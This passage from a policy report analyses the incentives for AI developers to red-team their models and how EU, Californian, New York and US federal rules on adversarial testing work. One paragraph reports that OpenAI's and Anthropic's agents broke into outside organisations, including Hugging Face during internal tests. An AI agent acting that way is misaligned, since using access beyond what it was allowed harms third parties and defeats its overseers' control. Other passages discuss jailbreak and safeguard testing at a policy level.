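| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed or safety | Everyone | Less safety | As part of safety spending |
| Choi and colleagues | Release date | The firm and the public | Release too early or too late | As a test of fixed quality |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who bears the loss. When a chatbot misleads an agency's customers, the agency pays, and a rival with a better chatbot can take its business. But the victims may be strangers to both companies if a model helps someone build a weapon. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI companies. It predicts that fierce competition will lead them to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that they neglect catastrophic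 risks, and cites reports that they have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities.

In the AGI race, a firm suffers as much from a catastrophe that a rival causes as from one it causes itself, so its own caution protects it only in the cases where it would have won.

Buyers must also be able to see safety before they can pay for it. Customers in Tsoy's model know exactly how much the provider has invested in safety, while real customers mostly see a system card and perhaps a ranking.

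A delay costs a developer more when being first is worth more. An extra month of red teaming costs a travel agency's supplier a month of sales. If the leader keeps 80% of the market, or wins the only prize, the same delay could cost far more than any red team's budget.

A single developer can face all of these situations at once. It may compete hard to stop prompt injection, which harms paying customers, and do too little about chemical weapons, which mostly threaten other people. That would fit Gray Swan's results for Google, whose newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection but had weaker chemical safeguards than OpenAI's. One company is weak evidence, though, and Google may have found prompt injection easier to prevent than chemical misuse.

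The models are worse at explaining the large differences that FAR.AI measured between developers, because in most of the models all firms are identical. In an extension with unequal firms, Tsoy finds that those with more to lose from accidents invest more. Some developers may have thought they had more to lose, or cared more about safety than about profit.

### Red teaming as a signal to customers

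A company whose customers can't observe its security has less reason to pay for it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper from February 2024, models this problem for ordinary cybersecurity and finds that firms may try to signal their investment to attract clients, but still invest too little. In the model, either a minimum standard or a law that moves the losses from clients to firms corrects this.

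Red teaming works as a signal only if developers with poor models have reason to avoid the test. Suppose a published pass brings in $10 million of business and the test costs $2 million. If a good model passes 90% of the time and a poor one 10%, the good model's developer expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 2 = $7 million, while the poor model's developer expects to lose $1 million and doesn't take the test. If the test is so easy that the poor model passes 60% of the time, its developer expects to gain $4 million and takes the test too. Customers then learn much less from a pass. Even an expensive test is a weak signal if poor models usually pass it, or if developers can hide failures and publish only passes.

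Such a signal has a different use in each model. In Tsoy's model, the provider earns a return on safety only through higher prices. If customers couldn't see its investment, they would pay the same price either way, so it would invest nothing beyond the baseline. Credible outside testing would restore its reason to invest. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a public ranking that added $25 million in lost sales to the developer's $20 million expected loss would raise its optimal spending from $3.5 million to about $5.7 million (√45 − 1).

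In the AGI race, rival firms are the more important audience for red teaming. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too. A promise alone won't convince them, because every firm wants its rivals to believe it will slow down, whether or not it plans to. Verified red teaming before each release could help, because rivals could check that the developer had spent the time.

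In the model by Choi and colleagues, developers keep their test results private. Publishing a bad result would warn the rival that its own similar product was probably unsafe. The public would benefit, but the rival would get this information without doing the testing.

### Red teaming as a benefit shared with rivals

A flaw found in one model often exists in others, so one developer's red teaming can protect its competitors. To see how this affects spending in the Gordon–Loeb example, suppose ten developers each face an expected loss of $20 million and share all their findings, which work equally well for everyone. If they spend *Z* million dollars in total, each has a remaining expected loss of 20/(*Z* + 1) million dollars.

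A developer acting in its own interest spends another dollar on red teaming only if that dollar reduces its own loss by at least a dollar. That is no longer the case once total spending, *Z*, reaches √20 − 1, or $3.5 million, regardless of the number of developers. The group's combined loss is 200/(*Z* + 1), so the best total for the group is again √200 − 1, or $13.1 million.

| Arrangement | Total spending | Remaining loss per developer | Total cost to all ten |
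|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its findings secret | $34.7 million | $4.5 million | $79.4 million |
| They share findings but decide separately what to spend | $3.5 million | $4.5 million | $48.2 million |
| They share findings and agree on total spending | $13.1 million | $1.4 million | $27.3 million |

If developers only share their findings, they save $31 million of duplicated work but nobody is safer, because each developer does less when it has the others' findings. Safety improves only when they also agree on how much to spend. Lentso (2025), a student thesis that extends Gordon and Loeb's model to two connected firms, likewise finds that the firms invest too little when one firm's protection adds to the other's. Letting the firms learn from experience doesn't solve the problem.

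Real findings carry over less completely than in the table, as Gray Swan's contests showed, so developers gain less from sharing them and have less opportunity to rely on one another.

Sharing also removes the competitive reason to invest. In Tsoy's model, a business gains partly because its costs fall while its rivals' costs stay the same. If every improvement were shared among all five businesses in the earlier example, each business would gain 57% less from making one. This is a good argument for having the provider do the work that all its customers need, since the provider doesn't compete with them.

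Developers racing to build AGI have an extra reason to share red-teaming findings, compared with companies in an ordinary market. If a rival's mistake could destroy your company along with everything else, making the rival's model safer protects you even if the rival wins. The exception is a finding that would also let the rival release sooner, because sharing it would reduce the developer's own chance of being first. Developers should therefore be most willing to share warnings about dangerous flaws, and least willing to share fixes that would take a competitor months to build.

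## Laws, standards and government access

Ten developers that share their red-teaming findings will still spend too little unless they also agree on how much to spend in total. A law can set a minimum for all of them, but among the main rules in Europe and the United States, only the EU's AI Act directly requires developers to attack their own models. State laws in California and New York mostly require developers to publish what they do, and a federal executive order calls for voluntary cooperation.

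| Rule | Must developers test? | Must they publish? | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | Evidence goes mainly to the regulator | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Only as their own published framework promises | Yes | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
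| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Yes | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | No | None | Voluntary |
| Developers' safety policies | As each company promises | As each company promises | None, unless a law enforces the promise | Voluntary |

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could harm public health, safety or society across the EU. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. These duties have applied since August 2025.

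The article doesn't specify how many testers, hours or attacks are enough. Developers can find more detail in a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a company that signs must do before it releases a model:

- match the skill and tools of the people who might misuse the model when testing what it can do
- test whether the safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and retraining
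- give testers enough time, computing and access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards
- have qualified outsiders run evaluations too, unless the model is no riskier than an accepted earlier one or an early search finds nobody suitable
- send the AI Office a report with the results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- release the model only if the company judges the risks acceptable.

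The requirement to match real attackers is demanding. A developer that ran only an old list of hostile prompts would not meet it, now that automated attackers can adapt to each defence. The release condition is much looser, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The random samples let the AI Office check a company's grading, which matters given how much graders disagree. But if a company had misgraded a fifth of its results, five samples would include no error about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), though the AI Office can ask for more.

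The Code gives 20 business days (four working weeks) as an example of a suitable minimum for most evaluations. OpenAI and Google signed the Code, but neither has reported giving an outside tester more than three weeks of continuous access before release. This suggests that the Code calls for more time than leading developers were giving. It doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and include time for designing the tests and analysing the results.

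After release, signatories to the Code must give independent evaluators free access to their models and must not retaliate against them for publishing. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code, but their biology bounties require participants to maintain secrecy with no set end date. The Code may not cover those bounties, because it protects evaluators whom the company selects under published criteria. It also allows a longer delay when disclosure would materially increase the risk, but a company would struggle to justify a delay on those grounds for years after fixing the flaw.

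Signing the Code is optional. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that follow it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while others must show in some other adequate way that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't among the signatories, but it must still obey the Act. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan, who objected that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act."

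### Penalties and inspections

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue, although the fine must be proportionate. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

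These powers could change the spending calculation in the Gordon–Loeb model. A 1% chance of a €600 million fine is an expected cost of €6 million, more than any single red-teaming expense that can be estimated from developers' disclosures. A fine for inadequate testing also doesn't require that anyone be harmed, so it can apply to a developer whose failures would mostly hurt other people.

The European Commission gave itself unusually good access to models for its own tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask a developer for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see what the inspectors tried. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there appears to be an infringement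 and a risk of serious damage.

The regulation also addresses conflicts of interest by requiring the Commission, when it hires an expert, to consider whether that person has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but a strict reading would exclude many of the best testers, who make their living from such contracts. Gray Swan, Scale and FAR.AI, for example, all test models for developers.

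Staff numbers are another limit. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff members of the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. Those 40 people have to read reports from every major developer and investigate incidents.

So far, the reported enforcement consists mainly of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission asked what access outside evaluators received and what the companies did with the evaluators' recommendations. These questions are useful because a developer can pass a check on whether it ran a red team and still ignore everything the red team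 found.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office questioned the two companies about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. If the exclusion applies, the EU's adversarial testing rule does not cover models at the stage where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

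In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took a tougher line, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### California and New York

The strictest requirements of California's SB 53 apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, judges its safeguards and uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require the company to run a red team. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role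 in them.

The words "comply with" matter most for testing. If a developer's framework promises a month of outside red teaming before each release and the developer allows only a week, it has broken the law. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less, and they can weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 cost an estimated $1.4 million, so the fine alone would not give a profit-seeking company enough reason to run such a search, though the publicity might be a stronger incentive.

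New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it can have changed testing so far only if developers have been preparing for it.

Congress could still override both laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws.

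EU and California law each leave room for a different kind of evasion. A developer could test thoroughly for the EU's AI Office but tell the public little, or publish an impressive framework in California that commits it to very little testing. A company that obeys both laws has fewer ways to do either.

### Voluntary testing with governments

According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, US President Biden's October 2023 executive order imposed testing and reporting duties on developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

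Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes early government access to AI models voluntary. The National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

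The order's tests cover only hacking ability. It contains nothing about biological weapons and has no provision for measuring how hard the safeguards are to break. Its upper limit of 30 days is only slightly longer than the four-week minimum that the EU's Code suggests.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues in its subtitle that the voluntary framework has "mandatory implications". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. Developers know that officials can do this again, so their cooperation is not entirely voluntary.

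Developers had been giving the government access to their models well before the order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that had submitted models to CAISI for security testing. In arrangements like these, the developer provides early access and sometimes its internal rules or a version with fewer safeguards. Government experts attack the model and report what they find to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

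Government testing gives the developer a skilled attack team that doesn't work for a rival. The developer may also learn things that no contractor could tell it, because intelligence agencies know more than private firms about how states attack computer systems. The June order provides for sharing the classified assessments with developers where appropriate. A company can also tell customers that a government tested its model, which is more credible than the company's own assurance.

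Goodwill with officials seems a less reliable benefit. Anthropic cooperated with government testers before it released Fable 5, but this didn't prevent the shutdown. CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards may have helped bring the model back, but the published accounts don't establish that.

Under a voluntary agreement, the tester can't insist on a test. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 although AISI hadn't retested its final safeguards. The EU was in an even weaker position before August 2026, because it depended on companies' offers, such as Anthropic's offer to let the EU's cybersecurity agency use its Mythos model. It can now demand access and fine a company that refuses.

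### What developers promise

Most large developers also have written safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one as agreed.

All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests, which is the commitment most relevant to red teaming. xAI's policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lacks both this commitment and a schedule for evaluations. Without the commitment, tests may be too weak to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

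These counts cover what the policies contain, not whether companies follow them. Several developers have since weakened their promises to pause. Without a law like SB 53, outsiders can do little about a broken promise except point it out.

### A common standard for safeguards

A regulator that asks whether safeguards are adequate needs some way to decide. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a floor for resistance to known jailbreaks, and the draft severity scales grade one jailbreak at a time. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, attempted something broader in 2026 with *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Its seven recommendations are for developers to:

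1. report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, along with the rate of false positives
2. report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how capable the model is afterwards
3. assess the safeguards for each major way of offering the model, rather than once per model
4. specify how the safeguards must strengthen as the model gives more uplift, even within one capability tier
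5. report how they reassess and update the safeguards after new findings
6. give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more useful to science
7. add other kinds of oversight wherever they relax the restrictions for those researchers.

The second recommendation would help readers of system cards most. At present one developer reports hours of expert work, another reports attempts in a bounty, and a third reports nothing. With a standard measure, readers could compare the three without waiting for a group like FAR.AI to attack all their models. Some jailbreaks damage a model so much that its answers are useless, so asking how capable the jailbroken model is would also keep readers from overrating those jailbreaks.

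Following the third recommendation could expose gaps that tests of the public product miss, such as Anthropic's failure to apply its biology classifiers to its contractors' exchanges.

As with any benchmark, developers may train their models to pass shared ones. GovAI's plan partly guards against this by asking for robustness and false positives as well as benchmark scores. The report also sketches how to combine the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate what kind of attacker a product can withstand. These levels would be convenient for a regulator but would hide differences between products. A product with strong classifiers and poor account monitoring might get the same level as one with weak classifiers and good monitoring, although different attackers would get past them.

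GovAI's proposals are not binding, but the EU's Code could give them some force. The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, and the AI Office could come to treat a widely used standard as the state of the art.

### Whether the rules have changed anything

It is hard to tell whether any of these rules has made developers test more. Anthropic deployed its layered biology defences in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed its own in July, shortly before the EU's duty began to apply. They may have been preparing for it, since the Act had passed the year before, but both companies' own policies also called for such safeguards at about that point.

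Whether a company signed the EU's Code is evidently a poor guide to how much outside testing it discloses. Meta refused to sign but named eight outside testers for Muse Spark, while xAI signed the safety chapter but named no outside testers and assigned no risk level in its card for Grok 4.1. This comparison isn't a fair test of the law, because the Act binds Meta too, and both cards came out before the Commission could fine anyone. xAI may also have told the AI Office things it didn't publish.

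The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers reported with the Code's requirements for drawing out a model's capabilities. It was done only once, in November 2025, three months after the duty began, so it can't show a change. Repeating it for models released after August 2026 would give a rough before-and-after comparison.

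Even then, testing might have increased anyway because the models had become more dangerous. Researchers could allow for this by comparing companies a rule covers with companies it doesn't. Suppose the average access for outside testers rose from 10 days to 18 at covered companies and from 5 to 9 at the others. The rule's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, 8 − 4 = 4 days. The EU's rule is hard to study this way because nearly every leading developer sells in Europe. California's $500 million threshold is more promising because it separates companies that may otherwise be similar, but few companies near it train frontier models.

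The AI Office could contribute most of the missing data. It receives reports on how much access and time each signatory gave its testers, and it could publish yearly averages without naming anyone.

### Relief from competition or paperwork

The best argument for a common rule is that it lets companies do what they would prefer to do. In Choi and colleagues' example, two developers are racing to release, and both would earn more if a law made them wait for the safety test. Neither would lose ground by testing, because its rival would be testing too. This works only if the rule covers every serious competitor, and a European fine may do little to deter a developer outside the EU that releases an open-weight model.

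Critics worry that companies will satisfy the rule without finding any flaws, as the Chinese red-teamer did when he or she had to check a chatbot against thousands of forbidden terms. Companies can satisfy a precise rule mechanically, but a vague one leaves them unsure what they must do, which was part of Meta's complaint. The EU chose a vaguer rule that asks for the "state of the art". That seems better for red teaming, because any fixed list of attacks would be out of date within months, but it requires inspectors who know what the state of the art is.

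Testing rules can also favour large companies. Five experts working for 20 business days at $200 an hour would cost $160,000, which is 8% of revenue for a company that earns $2 million a year and less than 0.001% for one that earns $20 billion. This is a serious objection to a rule that covers all AI companies, but it is weaker against the present rules. California's strictest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The EU's testing duty applies only to the most advanced models, and a small company that can afford to train one can probably afford to test it. Small companies that sign the Code can also submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

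Companies could agree among themselves on a minimum amount of testing, but competition law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders in effect agreed to restrain competition when they publicly supported slowing AI down, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

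A lawsuit is only an allegation. Still, an agreement to slow development is easier to challenge under antitrust law than one to exchange jailbreaks. Sharing information about a flaw improves every product and restricts nobody's output. A joint promise to spend a month testing before each release would delay products that customers want, but this kind of agreement would also do the most to relieve competitive pressure. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal requirement to test avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another.
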